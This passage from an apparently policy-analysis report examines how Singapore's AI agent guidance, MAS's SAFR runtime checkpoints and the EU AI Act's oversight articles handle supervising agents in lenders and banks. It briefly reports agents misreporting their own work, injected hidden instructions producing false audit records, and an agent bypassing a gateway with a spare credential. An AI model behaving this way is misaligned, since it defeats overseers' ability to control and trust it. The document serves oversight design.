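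The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* reports more of the reply. Limits on an agent should depend on how sensitive its data and systems are, how much autonomy it has, how severe the harm could be and how far that harm could be remedied. Companies should restrict what agents can access instead of relying on instructions, monitor their behaviour, contain the consequences of failures and retain "appropriate human oversight". Teo did not define "appropriate" or promise a general requirement that a person approve high-impact actions.

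Answering further questions the next day, Tan said that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents, and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* quotes him encouraging private organisations to take appropriate care, even if they do not run essential services.

The latest debate, on 4 November, was about identifying agents. Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry in which anyone could check who an agent acts for and what it may do. The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents* reports that the government is still assessing whether a registry is needed. Jasmin Lau, who replied for the government, said it would work with industry to find out what is effective and step in where companies cannot fill the gaps. GovTech is building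 a register for government agencies that lists agents and the officers responsible for them. The register would show which officer should receive a citizen's complaint about a decision, but that officer might never have looked at the decision.

### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

The best reason for voluntary guidance is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. Teo said in July that the errors and risks of agents are "honestly not completely well understood", and that the government has to learn from its partners' experience (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). Guidance is easier to correct than a law, and IMDA revised the framework within about four months. Companies may also have been more willing to describe their difficulties because they did not have to fear enforcement.

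A badly written rule could also do harm. If Singapore required a person to approve every irreversible action, companies might hire people to click "approve" and then blame them when something went wrong. Green objects to such policies for this reason. The government also wants companies to use agents. According to Marketing-Interactive, IMDA aims to put guardrails in place without stifling innovation.

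Teo has warned that "a rigid requirement" for access to leading AI developers' models "could even be counter-productive", because the developers might cooperate less or share less information, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies*. This argument does not easily apply to human oversight of a lender's loan agent, because a lender that operates in Singapore has less freedom to withdraw.

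The main weakness of voluntary guidance is that the companies most tempted to save money on reviewers are also the least likely to follow it. Good reviewers are expensive, and a careful lender may lose business to one that approves loans in seconds without human review. A binding rule would impose the same cost on both lenders.

The framework also gives no rights to people affected by an agent's decision. If an AI agent wrongly refuses someone a loan, the applicant cannot use the framework to demand that a person review the case. Existing laws help if the refusal was unlawful, for example because it was discriminatory, but they may not help if the agent misread the applicant's payslip.

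Companies' own reports are also weak evidence that voluntary oversight works, partly because a company with poor results has little reason to volunteer a case study. Dayos, Tencent and X0PA describe sensible arrangements, but none of them reports what share of mistakes its reviewers catch.

Teo expects more formal arrangements eventually. In September she compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations give passengers the confidence to fly. The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* quotes her as saying that AI will need something similar "in time to come", once researchers have developed and tested the safeguards.

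The framework is voluntary but may still have some legal effect. When a member asked what standard of care deployers owe, the ministry answered by describing the framework. A court deciding whether a company had been careless might also consult it, although the ministry did not say that courts should.

Uncertainty about agents is a good reason not to fix the details of every checkpoint in law, but a weaker reason to leave everything voluntary, because some duties do not depend on knowing the best design. Singapore could require companies whose agents make high-impact decisions about people to test whether their reviewers catch mistakes, and to show the results to a regulator. The companies could still choose their own screens, tiers and triggers. The "independently verifiable evidence" on Teo's October list could become such a requirement if the government decides that reviewers are among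 the safeguards that need such evidence.

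## Singapore's guidelines for AI agents in banks and insurers

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, can already ask banks and insurers how they supervise their AI agents. In 2026 it published two documents on AI. The Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on 7 October, state what MAS expects of financial institutions. "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime" (SAFR), published on 3 July, proposes a way to check each of an agent's actions before the agent carries it out. MAS wrote SAFR with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa.

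SAFR has no regulatory force. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it does not indicate what future guidance will contain. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* can give a different impression, because it reports that MAS "is asking banks" to check agents before they act and mentions only later that SAFR isn't binding. A bank can ignore SAFR without failing any supervisory expectation, but adopting all of it may not be enough to meet the Guidelines.

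### What the Guidelines expect

The Guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists AI agents among the forms covered, and MAS had told Parliament in August that agents would be in scope. The Guidelines would apply to the lender from the earlier examples if it were a bank, but the Ministry of Law regulates licensed moneylenders.

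MAS has chosen principles over detailed rules. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, human oversight is one of several controls, along with testing, monitoring and cybersecurity, that an institution should apply in proportion to the risk. Each institution has to decide which of an agent's actions a person should approve.

A bank rates the risk of an AI tool by considering what could happen if it performs badly and how much autonomy it has. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* gives examples of low and high risk. Basic policies, such as a ban on entering clients' information, are enough for AI that proofreads emails or summarises internal meetings. AI that helps decide on credit or insurance needs much stricter controls, partly because it could unfairly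 deny people a loan or insurance. EU law also singles out credit decisions.

A bank should rate an agent by what it can do rather than by the kind of text it writes. The lender's email agent is close to the proofreading example only if it can draft replies but not send them.

The draft Guidelines that MAS put out for consultation in *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) used impact, complexity and reliance to rate AI risk. Reliance covered both the AI's autonomy and the degree of human oversight, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. A bank could therefore get a lower risk rating for oversight that catches few mistakes. For example, if a loan officer must approve every refusal, the loan agent looks less autonomous and may get a lower rating, even if the officer approves each one in two seconds. A bank should count its reviewers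 in the rating only after testing how many mistakes they catch.

A bank or insurer that buys an agent from a supplier remains responsible for it. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* reports that institutions should obtain enough assurance from suppliers, check that the AI suits its intended use, and add their own controls where the assurance falls short. If an institution still cannot reduce the risk to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

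If the lender rents its loan agent from a software company that does not announce model changes, it could run the same 200 old applications through the agent every week. If the answers change, the lender could hold all refusals for a loan officer to review. The lender can realistically suspend the agent only if it still employs people who can assess loans themselves.

### Legal weight and dates

Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains that breaking MAS guidelines is not a criminal offence and carries no civil penalty, whereas MAS notices are legally binding. But how well an institution follows the guidelines can affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk, and MAS can require the institution to fix any shortcomings. The Guidelines therefore have more force than IMDA's framework, since no supervisor checks whether ordinary companies follow the framework. But like the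 framework, they probably don't give loan applicants a right to a new decision if an AI agent wrongly refuses them.

The Guidelines take effect in two phases. From 7 October 2027, institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4, which cover board and senior management responsibilities, an inventory of the institution's AI, and the risk ratings. They should meet Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, or 8 October according to The Straits Times. This later phase includes human oversight, third-party AI and most of the other controls.

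The order is logical, because a bank can't match controls to the risk of agents it doesn't know it has. But it also means that a bank could list its loan agent in October 2027, rate it as high-risk, and have another year before MAS expects its human oversight to meet the Guidelines. During that year, the agent may decide thousands of applications a month.

MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful, so banks may get specific advice on overseeing agents before the general expectations on human oversight apply. A bank building approval checkpoints now should make them easy to adjust.

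### How SAFR handles a payment

SAFR's premise is that people cannot approve everything an agent does. *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, by the software vendor Akka, quotes a passage that calls such oversight "operationally impossible" at the volume and speed of agents' decisions. The alternative is a software checkpoint between the agent's decision and its execution, which passes only some actions to a person.

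Suppose a bank's agent is about to pay an IT supplier's monthly invoice of S$6,000. It first fills in a governance envelope, SAFR's term for a structured record of the proposed action, the reason for it, and the supporting evidence. Here the envelope would contain the amount, the supplier's account, the invoice, and a list of the checks the agent has made. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the four components that then handle the envelope.

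The **agent identity** check comes first. It confirms that the request comes from an agent on the bank's register, and blocks requests from unregistered agents or programs posing as registered ones.

The **controls repository** holds the rules for the payment, which come from the bank's policies, regulation, product terms and the limits that users have set. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) distinguishes two types of rules. Some have an exact answer, such as whether S$6,000 is within the agent's limit. Others require a judgement that software can only estimate, such as whether the evidence is good enough.

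The **disposition engine** applies the rules and picks one of SAFR's four outcomes: execute the payment ("auto-execute"), execute it and flag it for monitoring ("observe"), hold it for a person ("escalate"), or reject it ("deny"). Boksic lists five factors that should influence the choice: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is.

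The **audit log** records the envelope, the rules applied, the outcome, the reason for it, and how long each stage took. New entries can only go at the end, and any tampering with old ones leaves a trace.

The table below gives an example with invented limits. The agent may pay a known supplier up to S$10,000 by itself. A person must approve larger payments and any payment to a new account. The agent may never pay more than S$100,000. The software flags any payment more than 50% above the supplier's average.

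| Proposed payment | What the rules find | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| S$6,000 to the usual account | Known supplier, normal amount | Execute |
| S$9,500 to the usual account | Within the limit, but 58% above average | Execute and flag |
| S$6,000 to a new account | Changed account number | Hold for a person |
| S$600,000 to the usual account, because the agent misread "6,000.00" | Above the agent's maximum | Reject |

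A payment can meet several of these conditions at once, in which case the strictest should apply. For example, a payment of S$9,500 to a new account has to wait, although the amount alone would only get it flagged.

Because flagging does not stop a payment, the bank has in effect chosen to review this one after the fact. By the time an employee looks at the S$9,500 the next morning, the supplier has the money. That is tolerable with a supplier the bank has used for years, who can deduct the excess from the next invoice, but it would be a poor choice for a payment to a stranger.

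A person can add most when reviewing the held payment. Fraudsters often send companies false notices that a supplier has changed banks, and an agent that reads such a notice may treat it as genuine. The reviewer should see the old and new account numbers and the source of the new one, then phone the supplier on a number the bank already had. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs now tie each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account and keep the approval outside the agent, the same safeguard as for database deletions.

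SAFR is also meant to improve how a case reaches the reviewer. The paper, as Boksic quotes it, describes today's method as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors. An employee who sees such an alert late may not know whether the agent is still waiting or somebody else has handled the case.

### Building the checks in or intercepting calls

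According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can install SAFR in two ways. With native integration, the bank builds the agent to produce a governance record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the requests an existing agent sends to other systems.

Native integration gives the checkpoint more information, because the agent can attach the invoice and its reasons. But the bank must be able to change the agent, which may be impossible if a supplier runs it. The agent also writes part of the record itself. Boksic reports the paper's warning that an attacker could use hidden instructions to make an agent produce a false but internally consistent record. For example, the agent might state that it had matched the invoice to an order when no order existed.

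A gateway can work with an agent the bank bought, and it checks the actual request, including the amount and account number. It may have little information about why the agent made the request. It also checks only the requests that pass through it, so an agent that found a spare credential, as PocketOS's did, could bypass it. To prevent this, the payment system has to reject every request that does not come through the gateway.

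The two methods work better together because the gateway can compare the agent's envelope with the request that arrives. If the envelope gives the supplier's usual account and the request contains another, the gateway can reject the payment without determining whether the agent made a mistake or someone manipulated it. Boksic also argues for an independent record of agents' requests. His company, Treblle, sells software that makes such records, but his argument is sound because agents have often misreported their own work.

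Either method fails if the checkpoint can judge an action but not stop it. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, points out that many companies can score risks and detect anomalies, but nothing in the live process enforces the results, so the work carries on. It also warns about systems with no plan for a checkpoint failure. A bank might hold supplier payments until the checkpoint is working again, but it needs another way to pay salaries that are due that day.

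### What the companies tried

The paper includes examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. In payments and treasury work (managing a company's cash), agents carry out routine transactions within preset limits. The method suits this work well because software can check an amount or a recipient exactly.

In wealth management, agents read documents and write structured assessments for compliance reviews, with each agent confined to a narrow task. Limits on what an agent can do offer less protection here, because it can stay within its task, move no money and still write a wrong assessment. For example, it might overlook a page showing that a client's wealth came from a different source than the client claimed. A rule-based check can confirm that the agent opened every document, but someone has to compare the assessment with the documents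 to find out whether the agent interpreted them correctly.

A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* says that companies have tested the approach in these areas. The published accounts describe what the agents were allowed to do, but not what share of bad actions the rules caught. This is evidence that a company can use such a checkpoint in real work, but only weakly suggests that the checkpoint picks the right cases. MAS expects a new body, the Future of Finance Institute, to support further pilots, which could measure the share of bad actions caught.

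### When software decides what people see

The main benefit is that reviewers spend their time where mistakes are more likely. Suppose a bank's agent proposes 10,000 payments a month, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who spent 33 seconds on each would need about 92 hours. If the software holds only 300 for review, including 80 of the wrong ones, the reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in 50 hours. More than a quarter of the held payments would be wrong, compared with one in 100 of all proposed payments, so the reviewer would have a reason to keep looking for mistakes.

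In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the best screen caught 76% of the mistakes they saw. At that rate, the reviewers would stop about 61 of the 80 mistakes they see. Reviewing all 10,000 payments would be better only if they caught more than 61 of the 100 mistakes. That seems unlikely, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused late in a session.

But the rules also limit how many wrong payments the reviewers can stop, because the other 20 never reach them. If the rules had picked out only 40 of the 100, the same reviewers would have stopped about 30, and better training or a better screen could not have raised that number above 40.

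Mistakes that look ordinary are the hardest for rules to catch. If the IT supplier sends the same invoice twice, the second payment is also S$6,000 to the usual account, so the software executes it. The bank can add a rule against duplicates if it anticipates them, but a rule may not be able to detect that a supplier has charged for work it never did.

A wrong limit does more damage than a tired reviewer because the software applies it every time. If someone types S$100,000 instead of S$10,000, every normal-looking payment to a known supplier below the new figure goes through without approval, and the audit log records each one as following the rules. Changing a limit should therefore need a second person's approval, and the agent should have no access to the settings. The Guidelines make the board and senior management responsible for how much risk a bank accepts. Setting the limit at S$10,000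 is a decision about that risk, even if an engineer enters the figure.

Limits can also be too strict. If the bank held every payment above S$500, most of the 10,000 might be back in the queue, and the reviewers would soon approve them by reflex.

The choice of what to measure matters as much as the number. If a bank sorts the loan agent's decisions by the money at risk, it will send large approvals to a loan officer, because a bad loan costs the bank money. A refusal puts none of the bank's money at risk, and refusals are too common to look unusual, so the software would issue them without review. An applicant could then lose a flat over a misread payslip. SAFR's list of factors includes the effect on the customer, but the bank decides how much weight to give it. For loans, that effect should be enough by itself to send a refusal to a person.

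A bank can test its rules much as it would test its reviewers, and doing so costs less because fatigue does not affect software. It can run a copy of the system on known mistakes, such as duplicate invoices, changed accounts and misplaced decimal points, and count how many the software holds or rejects. Before changing a limit, it can run last month's payments through the new version to see which ones would no longer go to a person.

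Such tests only cover mistakes that somebody has thought of, so employees should also check a random sample of the payments that went through without approval. In the example, 20 of the 9,700 unreviewed payments were wrong, but a random sample of 200 would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. The bank would therefore need to keep sampling for many months and look most closely at whatever its suppliers and customers complain about.

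## The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement

Singapore leaves each bank to decide how much human oversight an agent needs. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires human oversight, but only for high-risk AI systems. A company therefore has to classify each of its agents to know whether the article applies. For agents that assess people's loan applications, the requirement starts on 2 December 2027.

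### Which agents are high-risk

Under Article 6, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system is high-risk in either of two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. The second is when its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. An office agent is much more likely to fall under Annex III than to be a safety component.

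Annex III includes AI systems intended to assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, unless they serve to detect financial fraud. The lender's loan agent is therefore on the list, though an agent that assessed only companies would not be. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, explains that credit scoring can deny people the chance to get a loan.

The lender's other two agents usually fall outside the requirement, since Annex III does not list answering questions about late fees or merging duplicate records. A new task can bring an agent under it. If the lender told the email agent to judge from customers' messages who could afford a larger loan, the agent would be assessing creditworthiness, which Annex III covers. If the agent ranked job applications that arrived by email, it would fall under the employment entries.

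The classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider has to assess this before supplying the system or putting it into service, so a loan agent can be high-risk before it has decided any applications.

Some of the Act's duties apply to other agents too. Providers must design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are AI, unless that is obvious. Companies must also support their staff's understanding of AI. They previously had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that requirement. The Act does not require a person to oversee an ordinary database agent.

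### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions. The last column gives a possible example for each.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Possible example at the lender |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Converting scanned payslips into text |
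| It improves the result of work a person has already completed | Correcting the grammar in a loan officer's refusal letter |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews its findings | Flagging a loan officer who has begun to refuse far more applications |
| It prepares for an assessment | Collecting an applicant's documents in one file |

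According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines do not treat a system as preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. An agent that collects an applicant's bank statements could qualify for the exemption, but not if it also adds a note saying "unlikely to repay".

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their economic situation. An agent that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay is profiling that applicant, so the lender cannot use the exemption, even if the prediction plays only a small part in the final decision.

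A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its assessment before launch and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Authorities can ask to see the assessment, but the provider does not need their approval to launch.

### Why an approver does not change the category

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a lender's high-risk loan agent would remain high-risk even if a loan officer approved every decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, in the Commission's view, human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so it has no effect on the classification. The Act requires human oversight for all high-risk systems.

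The Commission's approach seems safer than MAS's 2025 draft, under which human oversight could lower an agent's risk rating. If a careless officer's approval could take the loan agent out of the high-risk category, Article 14 would no longer require that oversight to be effective. One drawback is that a lender gets no lighter treatment for having excellent reviewers.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. However, national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

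The guidelines may still change. A consultation on them ran until 23 July, and in September the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described them as a draft. The compliance software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which has to supply a system that people can oversee. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood after the Omnibus, which left the article unchanged.

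Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Reading a log the next morning would probably not be enough by itself, because paragraph 4 requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation.

**The risks it should reduce.** Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For the loan agent, the obvious example is a refusal that discriminates against the applicant. Article 14 is not meant to protect the lender from losing money if the agent approves too many bad loans.

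Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the supplier of a loan agent might build in a stop control and instruct the lender to have a loan officer read every refusal.

Paragraph 4 lists five things overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column shows what each could mean for the loan agent.

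| What overseers must be able to do | What the loan agent might need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A list of known weaknesses, such as applicants with irregular income, and an alert if refusals suddenly double |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Training that includes examples of errors that reviewers have missed |
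| Interpret its output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 640 means, next to the documents behind it |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to take an application away from the agent, or to reopen a refusal |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state | A stop control that does not leave a loan half paid out |

The over-reliance requirement is the weakest of the five because warnings do not always change what people do, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed. A provider could formally comply by adding a slide to a training course. Paragraph 1 still requires oversight to be effective, but the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

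Monitoring also has to cover patterns across cases. If the loan agent starts to refuse twice as many applicants over 60, each refusal may look reasonable to the officer who reads it. The pattern appears only when software compares refusals by age over several weeks, and someone with the power to act on that comparison has to receive it.

Article 14 does not explicitly require a person to approve a high-risk system's actions before they take effect. A lender could let its loan agent issue decisions by itself and have staff monitor them, reverse the wrong ones and stop the agent if necessary. Whether this is enough would depend on the risks and the agent's autonomy. EU data protection law separately restricts important decisions made without human involvement.

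The article's strictest check, in paragraph 5, covers only remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to recognise people's faces from a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this check disproportionate, they can lift it for police, border and asylum authorities. A loan refusal does not need this confirmation, even though it may affect someone's life for years.

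### What the company using the agent must do

Article 26 sets out a deployer's duties. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a company must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It can organise its staff as it likes, provided it carries out the measures the provider has specified.

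Articles 14 and 26 cover most of the working test from the first section. Article 14 requires that overseers have information and a working control, and Article 26 requires that they have competence and authority. Neither article mentions time. A lender could give a trained loan officer full authority and an excellent interface, but also 900 applications a day, which leaves 32 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift without breaks. A regulator could reasonably treat enough time as part of the "necessary support", but the Act sets no maximum workload.

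The lender also has to monitor the agent. If the lender has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. Suppose a reviewer notices that the loan agent keeps refusing applicants on parental leave, although their income will soon recover. If this looks like discrimination, the lender must report it and suspend the agent, even if reviewers can correct those cases by hand.

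Deployers must keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months seems short for a lender. A customer refused a loan in January may learn in September that a colleague with the same income got one, and by then the lender might have deleted the logs of what the agent did.

Banks and other regulated financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them under EU financial services law. They keep the logs with their other regulatory records, and they still have to assign competent overseers.

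Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system is making, or helping to make, decisions about them. Under Article 27, a company that uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness must assess the system's effects on their fundamental rights before first using it, describe how it will carry out human oversight, and notify the authority of the results. This could be useful because the authority can then compare a lender's plan with what its reviewers do. The Omnibus lets companies reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment.

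### When a deployer becomes a provider

A provider has many more duties than a deployer. It must manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, assess whether the system complies with the Act and register it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that these duties are harder to meet after development, because providers are expected to comply throughout the development process.

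A lender that builds its own loan agent on another company's model is the provider of that agent, because it develops the system and puts it into service under its own name. The lender is also the deployer. The company that supplies the model has separate duties for the model.

A lender that buys an agent can still become a provider under Article 25, in any of three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
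- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the lender buys a general office agent, and the supplier's terms clearly prohibit customers from using it for credit decisions. A manager then writes a one-page instruction telling it to assess loan applications. The lender has probably become the provider of a high-risk system, even though no programmer has changed the software. Data Protection Report gives a similar example of a company that creates an agent to sift CVs.

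Article 25, as amended by the Omnibus, normally requires the original supplier to give the new provider sufficient documentation, explain the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and provide access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The lender in the example would therefore have to explain the agent's limits to its overseers without any right to ask the supplier what they are.

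### Self-assessment and fines

No outside body has to check the loan agent's oversight before launch. The Omnibus confirms that, among Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an independent body. A lender that builds its own loan agent therefore decides for itself whether people can oversee the agent effectively, and it has an interest in concluding that they can.

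Authorities can investigate later. The national financial supervisor normally does this for a bank's own loan agent. The Commission's AI Office supervises most agents whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as an agent that a model developer sells directly to businesses. National authorities, however, supervise the businesses that use these agents.

Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and deployers that breach these duties. The fines cover breaches of Article 14 because Article 16, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires providers to ensure that their systems meet all the requirements for high-risk AI. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this rule to slightly larger firms. A small lender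 with a turnover of €40 million could therefore face a fine of up to €1.2 million.

### When the rules start

These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus came into force six days before that and set new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
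| Products and safety components under Annex I, such as those in medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the Omnibus, the rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time. Companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing in any detail what regulators expected.

The high-risk rules will apply to systems already in use on the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A lender that puts a loan agent into service on 1 December 2027 could therefore run it without the oversight that Article 14 requires, but would need that oversight from the first loan application if it started the agent two days later.

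The exemption covers a whole type and model of system, so it could last for years. If a supplier lawfully sold the first copy of a loan agent in 2027, a lender could buy another copy in 2029 and still be exempt, provided the design had not changed. This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and avoid changing the design.

However, agents rarely stay the same for long because suppliers keep replacing their models. The recitals to the 2024 Act equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is broadly a change that the provider did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A new model that rejects different applicants than the old one did would probably count as one. A lender relying on the exemption will probably lose it at the next major upgrade, perhaps with little notice.

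### Standards and guidance on oversight

The Act leaves much of the detail to European standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

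One of those is about human oversight. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the English draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and accepted comments until 7 October. The draft contains terms, requirements and guidance for all sectors, and DIN says it is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service. It may therefore help a lender design its loan agent's controls more than decide how many applications an officer should review.

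The Commission has not yet published guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. Its draft guidelines on classification cover only whether a system is high-risk, and it has promised separate guidelines on complying with the requirements. It is also preparing guidelines on Article 25. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26 but sets no deadline for them.

For now, the most detailed official guidance comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), which developed a guide to Article 14 with companies in a pilot project. The guide is not binding and is partly out of date. It refers readers to a draft standard that was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together, but the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers only logging.

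In its guide, AESIA distinguishes three kinds of oversight. In the first, a person can intervene in every decision, which AESIA says is often neither possible nor desirable. In the second, a person can intervene during the system's life and monitor how it runs. In the third, people supervise the system's overall activity and decide whether and when to use it. AESIA expects more checks and governance when people can exercise less oversight.

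That advice suits agents well. A lender whose loan agent decides 5,000 applications a day cannot have an officer read each one closely, so it would need stronger testing before launch and tighter limits in software. The guide's measures for keeping overseers aware also include a "forced error", apparently a deliberate mistake like those in a planted-error test.

### Agents without one intended purpose

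The classification rules work best when a system has one clear purpose, such as scoring loan applicants. It is much harder to say what a general office agent is for, because the same agent can answer emails and assess job candidates. Such an agent is still clearly an AI system under the Act, whose definition refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and to decisions that influence virtual environments.

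Under the draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose depends on how the provider presents it. If the provider describes the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's advertisements show the agent scoring loan applicants.

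This stops suppliers from avoiding responsibility for an agent they sell for all purposes. It might also have the odd result that an agent advertised as able to "automate any business process" is high-risk even at a lender that uses it only to answer questions about late fees. Most suppliers will probably respond by excluding high-risk uses clearly and consistently. Customers who ignore the exclusion then become responsible, and they may get no help from the supplier.

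An agent might also drift into a high-risk use without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the lender tells its email agent to "deal sensibly" with customers who ask for more time to pay. The agent starts to estimate from their past messages who is likely to repay, and offers extra time only to those customers. This is very close to assessing creditworthiness, but neither the supplier nor the lender has knowingly changed the agent's purpose.

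Article 25 refers to a company that modifies a system's intended purpose, and it is unclear whether giving an agent such a vague instruction counts as doing so. The lender can avoid the question by restricting what the agent can do. If software lets the agent offer every customer the same 14 extra days and sends all other requests to an employee, the agent does not need to rank customers.

### Chains of agents

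Companies often connect several agents, so a harmless task can become part of an important decision. At the lender, the email agent might extract an applicant's income from their letter, the database agent might add the figure to their record, and the loan agent might use it to refuse the loan. Only the loan agent assesses creditworthiness, but a mistake by either of the others can cause a refusal.

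According to Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat connected systems as one AI system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. This includes agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules by splitting one loan agent into five smaller ones that each perform a "narrow procedural task".

The approach makes sense, but it leaves the lender to decide which agents belong to the system. An agent that extracts income from letters for loan decisions probably does, while one that corrects postal addresses in the same database probably does not, unless the loan agent uses addresses to assess applicants. Which agents belong can change whenever somebody connects another agent or gives an existing one access to new data, so the lender needs an up-to-date record of which agent uses which information.

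If the agents come from different suppliers, the lender that combined them is likely to be the provider of the whole chain. If so, it must let overseers see the whole chain. A loan officer who sees only the last step, with an income of €1,900 and a recommendation to refuse, cannot tell that the income in the letter was €2,900. The screen should show where each figure came from and let the officer open the original.

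The stop control has to cover the chain as well, including any refusals already waiting in the email agent's queue.

### Stopping halfway through a transaction

Article 14 requires a control that stops the system "in a safe state", but does not define the term. A factory robot may only need to stop moving and hold its load. Stopping other machines immediately can be dangerous. One of AESIA's examples is a smart insulin pump, and a patient whose pump suddenly stops may still need insulin.

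An agent that acts through several computer systems has a similar problem. Suppose the loan agent pays out a €5,000 loan in five steps:

1. It records the approval.
2. It opens a loan account.
3. It sends the money to the customer's bank.
4. It marks the loan as paid.
5. It emails the customer.

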